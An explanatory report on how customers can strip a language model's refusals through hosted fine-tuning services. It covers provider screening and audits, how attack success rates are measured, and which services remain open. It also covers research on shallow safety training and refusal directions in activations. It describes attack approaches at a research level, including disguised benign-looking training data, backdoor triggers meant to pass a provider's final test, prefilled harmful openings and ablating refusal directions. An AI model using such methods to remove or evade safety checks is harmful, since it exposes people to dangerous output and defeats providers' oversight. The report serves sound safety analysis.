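# Removing a model's safety training through a fine-tuning service: what limited access prevents and what it does not

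## How fine-tuning services work and how safety removal is measured

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that its developer sets during training. Before release, developers usually add safety training, which makes the model refuse harmful requests, such as those for malware or instructions for building a weapon. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, so that it does a particular task better or answers in a particular style. Several AI companies sell fine-tuning as a hosted service, in which a customer uploads data, the provider fine-tunes its own model on that data, and the customer queries the result. The customer has only black-box access, which means they can use the model through its interface but have no access to its weights, its gradients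 (the corrections that training computes for each weight) or the training code.

Training that changes a model's style can also weaken its refusals. Safety removal means that a fine-tuned model complies with harmful requests that the original model refused. *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, describes an early demonstration. Researchers used OpenAI's public fine-tuning interface, without access to the model's weights, to train GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples. The training cost less than $0.20 and made the model answer a wide range of harmful requests.

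### One job from upload to monitored use

To start a fine-tuning job, the customer uploads a file of examples and chooses a base model and a training method. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide to a platform that the company is now winding down, sets a minimum of ten examples and recommends starting with 50.

The provider then checks the data. According to OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, automated screening begins when the customer starts a job, not when the file arrives, and a file that has passed does not need to be screened again. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud, describes a similar step in its *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, which dates from when GPT-4o was among the newest models open to fine-tuning. If the data contain violent, sexual, hateful or self-harm content above severity thresholds that customers cannot change, the job fails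 and the customer receives a message naming the categories.

Training takes minutes or hours. During a supervised job, OpenAI saves a usable copy of the model, called a checkpoint, after each epoch (one pass through the data) and keeps the last three. When training ends, the provider tests the finished model. OpenAI assesses the model's answers in 13 safety categories, each with its own pass threshold, and blocks deployment if too many answers in any category fail. Microsoft simulates conversations with the model and records only whether it can be deployed.

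A fine-tuned model that passes the provider's checks receives an identifier, and the customer queries it through the same interface as any other model. The provider can still monitor how the model is used. Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for Azure OpenAI Service* describes how prompts and outputs are analysed for harmful content and for patterns that suggest misuse. Research settings often leave this stage out. *Fine-Tuning Jailbreaks under Highly Constrained Black-Box Settings* (Li, Wang and Li, 2025) models a provider that filters the data, trains defensively and audits the finished model. The modelled pipeline ends at release, so a successful attack in it doesn't show whether monitoring would have caught the customer afterwards.

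### Training methods and low-rank adapters

In supervised fine-tuning, the customer supplies prompts and the answers the model should give. Training adjusts the weights to bring the model's predictions closer to those answers, and the model learns whatever features the examples share, as OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Techniques* (2025) explains. Customers typically use this method to adjust tone and format.

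In preference fine-tuning, the customer supplies a preferred answer and a rejected answer for each prompt, and training makes the model favour the preferred one. The usual method is direct preference optimization (DPO). OpenAI's *Direct preference optimization* describes a setting called beta, which customers can set between 0 and 2 to control how closely the new model keeps to its previous behaviour. A low value gives the new preferences more weight.

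In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer supplies prompts and a grader instead of example answers. The grader is code or another model that gives each answer a score. The service samples several answers per prompt, scores them, and changes the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. OpenAI warns that the method cannot work if the model never succeeds at the task, because there is no success to reinforce. The three methods also pose different screening problems for the provider, because a supervised training file shows the behaviour the customer wants, while in a reinforcement job much of that information is in the grader.

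Any of these methods can train all the weights or, as in low-rank adaptation (LoRA), only a small addition to them. LoRA freezes each chosen weight matrix W and learns two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and adapters of rank 8 (the inner dimension shared by B and A), LoRA trains 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million, or 0.4% as many. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, a survey by Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), credits such parameter-efficient methods with bringing fine-tuning within reach of individual developers.

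### The limits on an attacker

That survey classifies attackers by their access. Some can edit the weights directly, some can publish a harmful adapter for others to download, and some can slip examples into another party's training data. An attacker at a fine-tuning service can only upload data and observe the output. Even so, "black-box" covers many different situations, and it helps to consider each limit on the attacker separately, because a study may restrict the attacker tightly in one respect and loosely in another.

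One limit on the attacker is the data, meaning how many examples they may submit and what those examples can contain and still pass the provider's check. Money is a separate limit, although more data costs more where the provider charges by the amount of text. *No, of Course I Can!* (2025) capped its attack on GPT-4o at $100 of credit, which paid for roughly 1,000 examples, but allowed up to 5,000 for models that the researchers could train themselves. Fees do little to limit repeated attempts if failed ones are free. Microsoft, for example, does not charge for a job that its safety checks reject.

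Customers can also choose some training settings. OpenAI's job records list the number of epochs, the batch size (how many examples go into one update) and a multiplier on the learning rate (how large each update is). Preference jobs add a number called beta, and reinforcement jobs add a grader, which gives the customer much more freedom than a single number does. A researcher with an open model can vary all of these and more, so results from open models may overstate what a customer could do through a service that offers few settings.

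An attacker's knowledge also matters, and the survey by Li and colleagues divides it into knowledge of the task and its data, of the training configuration, and of the defences. The 2025 jailbreak study by Li and colleagues assumes an attacker who knows that the provider filters data but not which filter it uses, and who cannot observe the model during training. An adaptive attacker, who designs the attempt with the defence in mind, needs at least some of this knowledge. Providers reveal a little of it because a customer whose job has failed by mistake needs to know which category to fix.

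Finally, the attacker is limited by how many queries they can make to the finished model and by whether anyone reads those queries. Studies rarely treat this as a constraint on the attacker, but it directly affects how to interpret their success rates.

None of these limits depends on the customer having bad intent. A customer can remove or weaken safety training through the same service deliberately or by accident, and the experiments behind the Stanford HAI brief covered both. The researchers first trained on openly harmful examples, then on 10 to 100 examples that were written to make the model more responsive to its user and that moderation tools did not flag. Both produced a model that complied with a broad range of harmful requests. Finally, they trained on popular, harmless datasets, which also weakened refusals, though less. A customer who weakens refusals by accident would presumably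 welcome a test of the finished model, but an attacker may prepare for it, for instance by training in conditional behaviour (also called a backdoor), which a model shows only when the input has a particular feature.

### Attack success rate

The standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers harmfully according to a stated judge. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, the practice of trying to draw harmful output from models, and found the measure in 66 of them. Each published figure depends on the choice of requests, the judge, and the rule for combining several answers to one request.

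Studies of fine-tuning often use two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HEx-PHI. AdvBench has 520 requests, and the papers in that review reused it most. HEx-PHI has 300, which *No, of Course I Can!* describes as a selection from AdvBench and a second dataset, HH-RLHF. If so, results on the two sets are not fully independent. They are also not interchangeable, since in tests by Li and colleagues, Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model from Meta, had a success rate of 0.3% on AdvBench and 2.1% on HEx-PHI before any fine-tuning. Any measurement of safety removal should be reported with this starting rate. If the behaviour may depend on a triggering feature in the input, the report should also give separate rates with and without that feature, as Li and colleagues do.

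The simplest judge looks for refusal phrases. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) counts an answer as a success if it contains none of about 30 such phrases. Many other papers ask a second language model to score the answer, often from 1 to 5, so the result depends on the cutoff. Li and colleagues count only a score of 5, whereas *DataShield* (2026) counts 4 and 5 and repeats the scoring with a second judge model. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) uses an even more lenient judge, which counts preliminary information, indirect support or partial answers as harmful. *Attack via Overfitting* (2025) uses a strict standard that separates answers that comply only in tone from those with actionable detail.

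Wan and colleagues tested how much such choices matter by running eight automated judges on the same 1,040 answers, which came from two models under a prompt-based attack. A human annotator found successes in 4.2% of one model's answers and 5.0% of the other's, while the automated judges' rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. For one judge that scored answers from 1 to 5, raising the cutoff from 3 to 5 lowered the success rate from 4.6% to 1.3%. All eight judges agreed on 928 of the answers, but the 112 on which they disagreed contained 39 of the 48 successes that the annotator had marked.

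The same data show that a judge can get the total nearly right while misclassifying many individual answers. OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged 58 answers, not far from the true count of 48 successes, but it missed 35 of those successes and flagged 45 other answers, many of them refusals that mentioned bombs. This is a reason for some caution about papers that validate a judge by comparing overall percentages with human ones, as *No, of Course I Can!* does on several hundred answers.

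Fine-tuning attacks usually produce far larger effects than a prompt-based attack with a 5% success rate, and for large effects the picture is better. Wan and colleagues also tested a method that suppresses refusal inside the model directly. Every judge rated it far above the prompt-based attack, but the gap ran from 58 to 91 percentage points depending on the judge and the model. So a jump from near zero to 90% is good evidence that refusal has gone, whichever judge a paper used. A difference of ten points between two papers may be nothing but a difference of judges. (The human labels came from a single annotator and covered only the prompt-based attack.)

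### Several answers to one request

A model's answers to the same request vary, and papers handle this differently. Li and colleagues sample five answers per request and count the request as a success if any of them is harmful. Averaging over the five answers is also defensible.

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer with probability 0.3 on each attempt, independently, for every request. The chance that all five answers to a request are harmless is 0.7⁵, or about 0.17. If an attack counts as successful when any of the five answers is harmful, the success rate is about 83%. Averaging over the same answers gives 30%.

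The two figures cannot be converted into each other. If the model always complied with 30% of the requests and always refused the rest, both rules would give 30%. But an average of 30% is compatible with any-of-five rates from 30% to 83%, and finding where a model falls in that range requires the results for each request. A paper that takes one answer per request with deterministic decoding, where the model always picks the most likely continuation, measures a third quantity.

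Some procedures select from more than five attempts. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) compares prompt-based attacks, one of which generates up to 25 answers per request and submits five final revisions for scoring. When an attack submits several answers, the highest score counts, so the rates measure the whole procedure, including selection. Counting a success in any of five attempts is reasonable for an attacker who can ask repeatedly and recognise a good answer. The average is a better measure for an attacker who has few queries or whose queries the provider monitors. Li and colleagues combine a generous rule on attempts, which raises the rate, with a strict cutoff on scores, which lowers it, so it is unclear whether their figures are high or low relative to another paper's.

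### Utility, and what compliance is worth

Fine-tuning that stops a model refusing may also reduce its utility, which is how well it does ordinary tasks. Li and colleagues measure utility as accuracy on ARC, a set of school science questions, and GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. *DataShield* instead has a judge model compare answers from before and after fine-tuning. Defences also need a utility test, since a model that refused everything would have a perfect safety score. *Beyond Safe Data* therefore uses 300 ordinary requests to check for over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. Only three of the 76 papers in the review by Wan and colleagues measured utility.

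Even a compliant and competent model may give little dangerous help. Wan and colleagues distinguish following an instruction from causing harm. In one case, a model asked for fake news wrote an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear. Two classifiers flagged it for violence, while two other judges treated it as parody. Wan and colleagues' own guideline deliberately set different standards for different requests. An answer about weapons or hacking counted as a success if it gave steps, even if the steps would not work, but fake news had to be plausibly harmful. A success on a weapons or hacking request therefore shows that the model tried to help, but not whether anyone could use the answer.

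Judges often lack the expertise to check whether an answer is correct. The annotator could assess code from experience but might accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country, and a judge model scoring a chemical procedure is arguably no better placed. The original model's abilities also limit what the fine-tuned model can do. The Stanford HAI brief interprets its results as the removal of guardrails over behaviour that was already present, since the models complied with kinds of request on which nobody had trained them. On that reading, a frontier model with a 95% success rate has lost no more of its refusal behaviour than a small, older model with the same rate, but it is much more dangerous.

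## Who can fine-tune which models, and under which checks

In August 2024, OpenAI announced that any developer on a paid tier could fine-tune GPT-4o (*Fine-tuning now available for GPT-4o*, 2024). As of December 2026, new customers cannot fine-tune any model on OpenAI's platform, and existing customers can do so for only a few more weeks. Microsoft still lets established customers fine-tune some of the same OpenAI models. Google is opening newer models to fine-tuning, and Amazon offers fine-tuning for its own Nova models and several open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

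### OpenAI's closing timetable

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service in steps. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting jobs from organizations that had never fine-tuned a model. On 2 July it also stopped accepting jobs from organizations that had not queried a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can create jobs until 6 January 2027.

Models that customers have already trained will keep running only as long as the base model does. On 14 January 2027, OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, the "mini" version of each, and the models fine-tuned from them. Someone who fine-tunes GPT-4.1 just before the training deadline will have about a week to use the result. OpenAI announced these shutdowns three months ahead, although its policy is to give at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline.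 It has not said that any such concern applies.

The choice of models had narrowed before the closure. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one customer counted only GPT-4.1 variants for supervised fine-tuning and only o4-mini, a small reasoning model, for reinforcement fine-tuning. Another pointed out that o4-mini had a shutdown date in 2026. By November OpenAI no longer listed o4-mini as awaiting shutdown, so reinforcement fine-tuning on its platform has probably ended.

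OpenAI gave commercial reasons for the closure. In an email quoted in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026), it told developers that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better, that prompting is now cheaper and faster, and that fewer uses therefore need fine-tuning. The closure may well reduce misuse, but the quoted passages do not mention safety, and OpenAI's rules sort customers by how recently they used the service, which has little to do with how likely they are to misuse it.

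### What Microsoft, Google and Amazon offer

Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Foundry service, has instead extended its support for fine-tuning them. In *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (2026), a Microsoft employee who posts as davevoutila told customers in February that from April Foundry would be the only place to fine-tune GPT-4o. Customers who wanted to keep that option had until 31 March to start using it. In April, Microsoft (2026) extended low-cost reinforcement fine-tuning of o4-mini to 13 regions, less than a month before OpenAI began to close its own fine-tuning platform.

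Microsoft's schedule for fine-tuned models, published by June 2026, lets existing customers train GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini until at least April 2027 and run the resulting models until October 2027. A fine-tuned GPT-4.1 model could remain in use at Microsoft for nine months after OpenAI shuts down its equivalent. Other customers lose access to training when the base model retires, which Microsoft had planned for October 2026. If Microsoft kept to those dates, they can no longer train any of the three. The schedule includes no GPT-5 model.

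For deprecated models in general, Microsoft defines an existing customer by Azure subscription. The subscription must have previously deployed that exact version of the model, and a new subscription in the same organization does not inherit access.

Google's simplest interface for developers has had no tunable model since May 2025, according to Google's *Fine-tuning with the Gemini API*, which directs customers to Google Cloud, the company's service for businesses. Google Cloud supports supervised, preference and reinforcement fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash left preview and became generally available on 20 November 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. Three Gemini 4 models also became generally available that month, but Google's long list of their functions, from computer use to office documents, doesn't mention tuning.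 The newest model that Google has announced as tunable is therefore a generation behind its newest models.

Access to other parts of Google's fine-tuning service has been more limited. In June 2026, according to Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models*, customers could use reinforcement learning only on Gemini 3.5 Flash and only through a beta version of the interface. In a post on Google's forum titled *Allowlist request*, a customer asked for permission to fine-tune Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The customer understood that Google was restricting access to a preview, and could see only the older Gemini 2.5 models listed as available for tuning.

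On Bedrock, the model service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), customers can start new fine-tuning jobs on only four of the 12 text-generating models that AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* listed in July 2026. Those four are Amazon's own Nova models, and the other eight were Claude 3 Haiku from Anthropic and seven of Meta's open-weight Llama models. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* forbids new fine-tuning jobs once a model enters the "Legacy" stage that precedes retirement. Claude 3 Haiku had already entered that stage in March in the only region where customers could fine-tune it, and AWS shut it down there in September. AWS retired four of the Llama models in July and moved the other three to Legacy on 30 September.

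AWS has meanwhile added other open-weight models. *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models with OpenAI-compatible APIs* (AWS, 2026) describes the February addition of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. A month later, AWS extended all three training methods to 12 more models, including the larger gpt-oss-120b, on SageMaker, a separate service where customers do not have to manage hardware (*Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models*, 2026). Google and Microsoft also fine-tune open-weight models for customers. Google's service lets customers train either a LoRA adapter or all the weights, and Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* gives Llama 3.1 as an example.

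The table covers only the companies' proprietary models, as of December 2026.

| Service | Newest models documented as open to new jobs | Who can start a job | When job creation ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini | Active existing customers | 6 January 2027 |
| Microsoft Foundry | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o4-mini | Existing customers | April 2027 at the earliest |
| Google Cloud | Gemini 3.8 Flash (supervised), Gemini 3.5 Flash (reinforcement, in beta in June) | New and existing customers | No date announced |
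| Amazon Bedrock | Nova 2 Lite, Nova Lite, Nova Micro, Nova Pro | New and existing customers | No date announced |

### The checks that providers document

OpenAI and Microsoft describe their checks in the most detail. OpenAI screens the data and tests each finished model in 13 categories. In 2024 it also committed to running automated safety evaluations on fine-tuned models "continuously" and monitoring how customers use them, so a model that passed its first test should be tested again later. OpenAI has not published how often it repeats the tests or how many models have failed a later one.

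Microsoft checks both the training data and the finished model's answers for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. It tests fine-tuned models with the same approach it uses for base models. Azure customers' own content filter settings do not affect either check.

Microsoft has four categories to OpenAI's 13, and none of the four is named for cybercrime or fraud. Microsoft may interpret "violence" broadly enough to cover instructions for weapons, but it is unclear whether a model that wrote malware on request would fail. Microsoft describes the two checks for GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4, but does not mention GPT-4.1, o4-mini or the open-weight models it now fine-tunes for customers, so it is also unclear whether the checks apply to them.

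Microsoft runs these evaluations in a private workspace in the customer's geography and does not store training data in connection with them. This protects the privacy of legitimate customers, many of whom train on confidential records. It may make it harder to notice that one customer has submitted a long series of slightly different jobs, unless Microsoft keeps other records that would reveal the pattern.

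Google's overview of tuning, its guide to reinforcement fine-tuning, and AWS's announcement of reinforcement fine-tuning on Bedrock describe no safety checks on the data or the finished model. This is weak evidence that the companies run no checks, because providers have reasons not to publish their defences. But outsiders cannot tell which checks a fine-tuning job on these services must pass, or compare providers' standards.

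Google does document a tool for monitoring use. Since 11 November 2026, a business that builds a product on Gemini can attach an anonymous identifier for each of its users to the requests it sends. If one user breaks the rules, Google Cloud can then act against that user without suspending the whole project. The identifiers help Google find a misbehaving user of an honest business's product, but they are much less useful when the business itself is the attacker, because the business supplies them.

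For reinforcement fine-tuning, a provider would also need to check the grader. Google Cloud accepts up to 16 weighted scoring functions in one job, including custom Python code and a web service the customer builds on Google's cloud. AWS also accepts custom grading code. Neither company says whether or how it inspects graders.

### Published attacks and current models

Much of what researchers know about fine-tuning services comes from experiments on models that customers now find hard or impossible to train. The demonstration in the Stanford HAI brief used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which does not appear in Microsoft's schedule for fine-tuned models or in the forum customer's count of what OpenAI offered. The $100 attack in *No, of Course I Can!* used GPT-4o, which apparently only existing Microsoft customers can still fine-tune. After 6 January 2027, nobody will be able to repeat either experiment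 on OpenAI's platform. If OpenAI has strengthened its checks since those experiments, outside researchers will be unable to measure the improvement.

The models that have replaced them are too new to have had much independent testing. By December 2026, Gemini 3.8 Flash had been generally available for supervised fine-tuning for only a few weeks. Earlier results give good reason to expect that fine-tuning can weaken its refusals too, but we cannot tell from them how much data that would take or whether Google's checks would stop the job.

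The GPT-4o numbers also may not carry over because many current models, including Gemini 3.5 Flash, can reason before they answer, whereas GPT-4o answers directly. Supervised fine-tuning on Google's service trains only the answer, while reinforcement fine-tuning trains the reasoning and the answer together. A model trained on supervised examples of harmful answers might therefore still reason its way to a refusal, or it might give the harmful answer anyway, and experiments on GPT-4o cannot show which.

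Services also differ in which training settings customers can control. According to Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*, customers can set the number of epochs, the learning rate and the adapter size, which determines how many weights training can change. OpenAI's job records contain no setting for adapter size. An attack study tuned to one service's options may understate or overstate what is possible on another.

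Results from open-weight models, by contrast, remain reproducible. Anyone with a copy of Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Li and colleagues tested, can repeat their measurements at any time. But it is a small model from 2023, and a researcher who trains it on their own hardware has to simulate the provider's checks.

### Restricting access as a safeguard

A provider that stops accepting fine-tuning jobs prevents every attack that needs a new one, including attacks with disguised data that any filter might miss. This protection is most valuable for the most capable models, so restricting fine-tuning of those models is important, though it attracted little attention. Microsoft's schedule for fine-tuned models includes no GPT-5 model, and Google launched Gemini 4 without announcing any way to tune it.

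OpenAI's closure is a weaker safeguard during the transition. Fine-tuned models remain available until their base models shut down, so a customer who had already removed a model's refusals could keep using it until 14 January 2027 unless OpenAI's tests or monitoring caught it. At Microsoft, a customer could keep using such a model until October. Customers who keep access do so because they used the service before, so an attacker with an old account would also qualify.

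Providers could instead admit customers according to who they are and what they intend to do. Google already does this with the versions of its Gemini 4 models for defensive cybersecurity, which it offers only to customers approved through its Fairwind Program. Similar vetting for fine-tuning would keep out anonymous attackers while leaving the service open to established businesses. It would not stop customers from weakening a model's refusals by accident, and small developers would probably find approval hardest to get.

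Closing a fine-tuning service affects many customers who meant no harm. OpenAI once reported that thousands of organizations had trained hundreds of thousands of models since it opened GPT-3.5 to fine-tuning in August 2023. In the forum thread about the closure, a customer asked whether the money spent training a GPT-4.1 mini model would be wasted once OpenAI retired the base model. In practice it will be, because OpenAI does not release the weights, so the customer cannot run the model elsewhere.

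OpenAI says these customers can use a newer model with a better prompt, which is probably true for many of them but not for all. The customer who asked Google for access to Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was building a live interview tool that needed fast replies, and had already tried everything they could with prompts. Microsoft gives the example of CoStar Group, which fine-tuned Ministral-3B, a small open-weight model from Mistral, to run property searches on Homes.com. CoStar chose a small model because it was faster to deploy and cheaper than a frontier model.

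A fine-tuned model often needs shorter instructions than a prompted one, because it has learned the task from examples. But from Gemini 3 onwards, Google Cloud charges 1.5 times the base model's price for queries to a tuned model. Fine-tuning is therefore cheaper than prompting only if it cuts the total number of tokens (the pieces of text by which providers charge) in each request by more than a third, before counting the cost of training. A customer can easily cut that much from long, repetitive instructions, but not from short prompts.

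The strongest reason to doubt that restricting access to fine-tuning is a safeguard is that customers and attackers can both use open-weight models instead. Someone who downloads gpt-oss-120b can train it on rented hardware, with no provider to screen the data, test the result or read the queries. Sawers reports that Laurie Voss of the software company Arize thinks a small group of companies is training models more than ever, with their own teams and computing clusters, while most developers have given up on training. Neither those companies nor a determined attacker needs OpenAI's service.

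Restricting access could even make accidental safety loss more common. When a business fine-tuned GPT-4.1 at OpenAI, its finished model was tested even if the business had not thought about safety. If the same business moves to an open-weight model on its own servers, it has to arrange that test itself and may not know that it should. Hosted fine-tuning of open-weight models could preserve some of this protection for honest customers if the host checks those jobs too.

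How much closing a fine-tuning service prevents therefore depends on how far the closed model is ahead of the best open-weight model that an attacker can train. If the two are about equally capable, closing the service mostly just inconveniences the attacker. If the closed model is far better at some dangerous skill, such as finding software vulnerabilities, keeping it out of fine-tuning services denies the attacker a capability they can't get elsewhere until an open-weight model catches up.

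## Why a small amount of training can undo refusal

A model learns chemistry or programming from a huge amount of text, and a few dozen more examples neither add much to that knowledge nor destroy it. But a few dozen examples can stop the model from refusing requests, and ten were enough in the demonstration on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Researchers have traced the difference to the part of an answer that safety training changes and to the few internal signals that refusal depends on. A short calculation below shows how training on one request can change the answer to another.

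### Safety training acts mostly on the first words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training is shallow, meaning that it mainly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens of an answer.

Refusals tend to open in the same way. When Qi and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B-Chat on a version of HEx-PHI with 330 harmful requests, it began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They then tested the base version of the model, which has had no safety training. It answered 68.6% of the requests harmfully, but only 2.1% when they made each answer begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". For the base version of Gemma-7B, an open-weight model from Google, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. A model trained only on general text already tends to continue a refusal as a refusal, so most of the measured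 effect of safety training can come from just making a refusing opening likely.

To find out whether existing models rely on this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared each safety-trained ("aligned") model with its base model by KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For a request x and an answer y, the divergence at position k is

D(k) = Σ P(v) · log [P(v) / Q(v)]

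The sum runs over every possible next token v. P(v) is the probability that the aligned model assigns to v after reading x and the first k − 1 tokens of y, and Q(v) is the base model's probability for the same token. If the two models agree exactly, D(k) is zero. If there were only two possible continuations, and the aligned model assigned a probability of 98% to refusing while the base model assigned 2%, D(k) would be about 3.7 (with natural logarithms).

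The answers y were harmful and came from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that no longer refused. D(k) therefore measures how much safety training changed the model's next-token probabilities at each point in a harmful answer. For both Llama and Gemma, D(k) is high over the first few tokens and much lower afterwards, so once a harmful answer is under way, the aligned model continues it much as the base model would.

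Common training methods do little to teach a model anything deeper than opening its answer with a refusal. People who write example refusals do not write answers that start out harmful and then turn into a refusal. Reward-based methods score the model's own answers, and once nearly all of those open with a refusal, the model rarely produces the harmful continuations that a low score could discourage.

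If safety training is shallow, supplying the start of a harmful answer should be enough to make the model continue it. Llama-2-7B-Chat gave a harmful answer in 42.1% of cases when given the first five tokens, and in 57.0% when given 40. The latter rate approaches the base model's 68.6%, but the comparison is rough because the base model was not given an opening.

If this explanation is right, fine-tuning on harmful answers should also change the probabilities of the first tokens most. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the gradients were largest at the start of the answer, and the token probabilities changed most there. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. Training methods that keep the first tokens close to their original probabilities preserve much of the refusal, which also supports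 the explanation.

But shallow safety training cannot fully explain why fine-tuning removes refusals. Qi and colleagues deepened the safety training of Llama-2-7B-Chat by teaching it to break off partway through a harmful answer and refuse. Supplying the start of a harmful answer then rarely worked, and the success rate with five tokens fell from 42.1% to 2.8%. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples still raised the success rate to 55.2%, compared with 88.9% for the ordinary model after the same fine-tuning. The researchers could only deepen the training of a finished model, so safety training that went deeper from the start might hold up better.

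Depth also varies with the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard preference training with the same training with examples presented in stages. Across three models, the staged version raised the average suppression of harmful tokens from 3.3 to 9.0 over positions 20 to 100 of a harmful answer. This made the models more robust to supplied openings, but the deepened Llama model shows that this robustness need not carry over to fine-tuning.

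A model's internal state still contains information about whether an answer is harmful well after the first few words, but ordinary safety training connects that information to refusal mainly at the beginning. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that opens the assistant's turn into the middle of answers and examined the model's internal state at that point. Harmful and harmless answers were easy to tell apart there, and became easier to tell apart as they grew longer.

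### Refusal depends on few internal directions

A model represents each token of text as a list of numbers, called an activation, which every layer updates. An activation can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, where a direction often corresponds to some feature of the text. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for a direction that corresponds to refusal by averaging a model's activations over harmful requests and over harmless ones, then taking the difference between the two averages.

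"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" reports experiments on 13 open-weight chat models with between 1.8 billion and 72 billion weights. In each model, removing one direction from the activations sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, Gemma 7B answered a request for three benefits of yoga by saying that yoga could be dangerous.

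Removing the direction had little effect on what the models knew, which is the most direct evidence that a model can lose refusal and keep its knowledge. Llama-3 70B's score went from 79.9% to 79.8% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and from 91.2% to 90.8% on GSM8K, a set of math problems. Its score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell more, from 61.8% to 59.5%. Arditi and colleagues point out that some TruthfulQA questions concern stereotypes and conspiracy theories, which are close to topics that models refuse to discuss.

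They also suggest that the small adapters used by many fine-tuning services are no obstacle to removing refusal. Removing one direction from the activations is equivalent to subtracting a rank-one matrix from each weight matrix that writes to them. A rank-8 LoRA adapter can represent this change in any matrix it covers. This does not show that ordinary fine-tuning makes a similar change.

Removing the refusal direction often leaves some refusal in place, contrary to what the single-direction account predicts. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) repeated the experiment and found that refusals of harmful requests fell from 68% to 20%. In the original study, Llama-2 7B answered 79.9% of harmful requests after the removal, but only 22.6% when it also received its standard system prompt, the instructions that precede a conversation. For Llama-2 70B, the figures were 62.9% and 4.4%.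 Qwen models showed no such difference.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, later found more directions by using optimization instead of averaging. In Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models, they found sets of up to five perpendicular directions, and any mixture of the directions in a set, with no negative amounts, also controlled refusal. They call the region formed by these mixtures a cone. They also found independent directions, meaning that removing one leaves the others as strongly expressed as before. In a two-billion-weight Gemma 2 model, removing four or more of these together undid refusal more effectively than removing the direction that Arditi's method finds.

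*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests that were too vague or beyond the model's abilities. The directions for different kinds were clearly distinct, but adding any of them raised refusals to a similar degree across all kinds of request. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model phrased its refusals. Removing the safety direction nearly eliminated refusals of harmful requests, but the model still declined 30% to 50% of requests in several categories unrelated to safety.

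The evidence therefore supports the claim that refusal depends on a small number of directions, though not on just one. The Qwen 2.5 models that Wollschläger and colleagues compared have activations with between 1,536 and 5,120 dimensions, and a cone of refusal directions spans at most five of them. Larger models in that family seemed to support cones with more dimensions, so refusal in frontier models may be less concentrated.

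Information about harm is spread across many more directions in the model's activations. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) studied fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 70B. The researchers trained a simple classifier to recognise harmful content from the activations, removed the direction it had used, trained another classifier on what remained, and repeated this 500 times. The classifiers stayed almost perfect for about the first 100 directions and better than chance until about the 300th. This shows that the information is highly redundant, but not that the model uses all of it. The researchers also altered activations along these directions to test for causal influence, but they present results for only a few sample prompts.

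If harmfulness can be read from hundreds of signals inside a model but only a few signals control refusal, fine-tuning could disconnect the two without erasing either. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reviews evidence that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, and that a prompt-based attack can suppress refusal while the harmfulness signal remains. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports a similar result for fine-tuning. It extracts a direction using harmful requests that a fine-tuned model had begun to accept. Adding this direction to harmless requests still caused many refusals, though slightly fewer when the model had trained on more examples.

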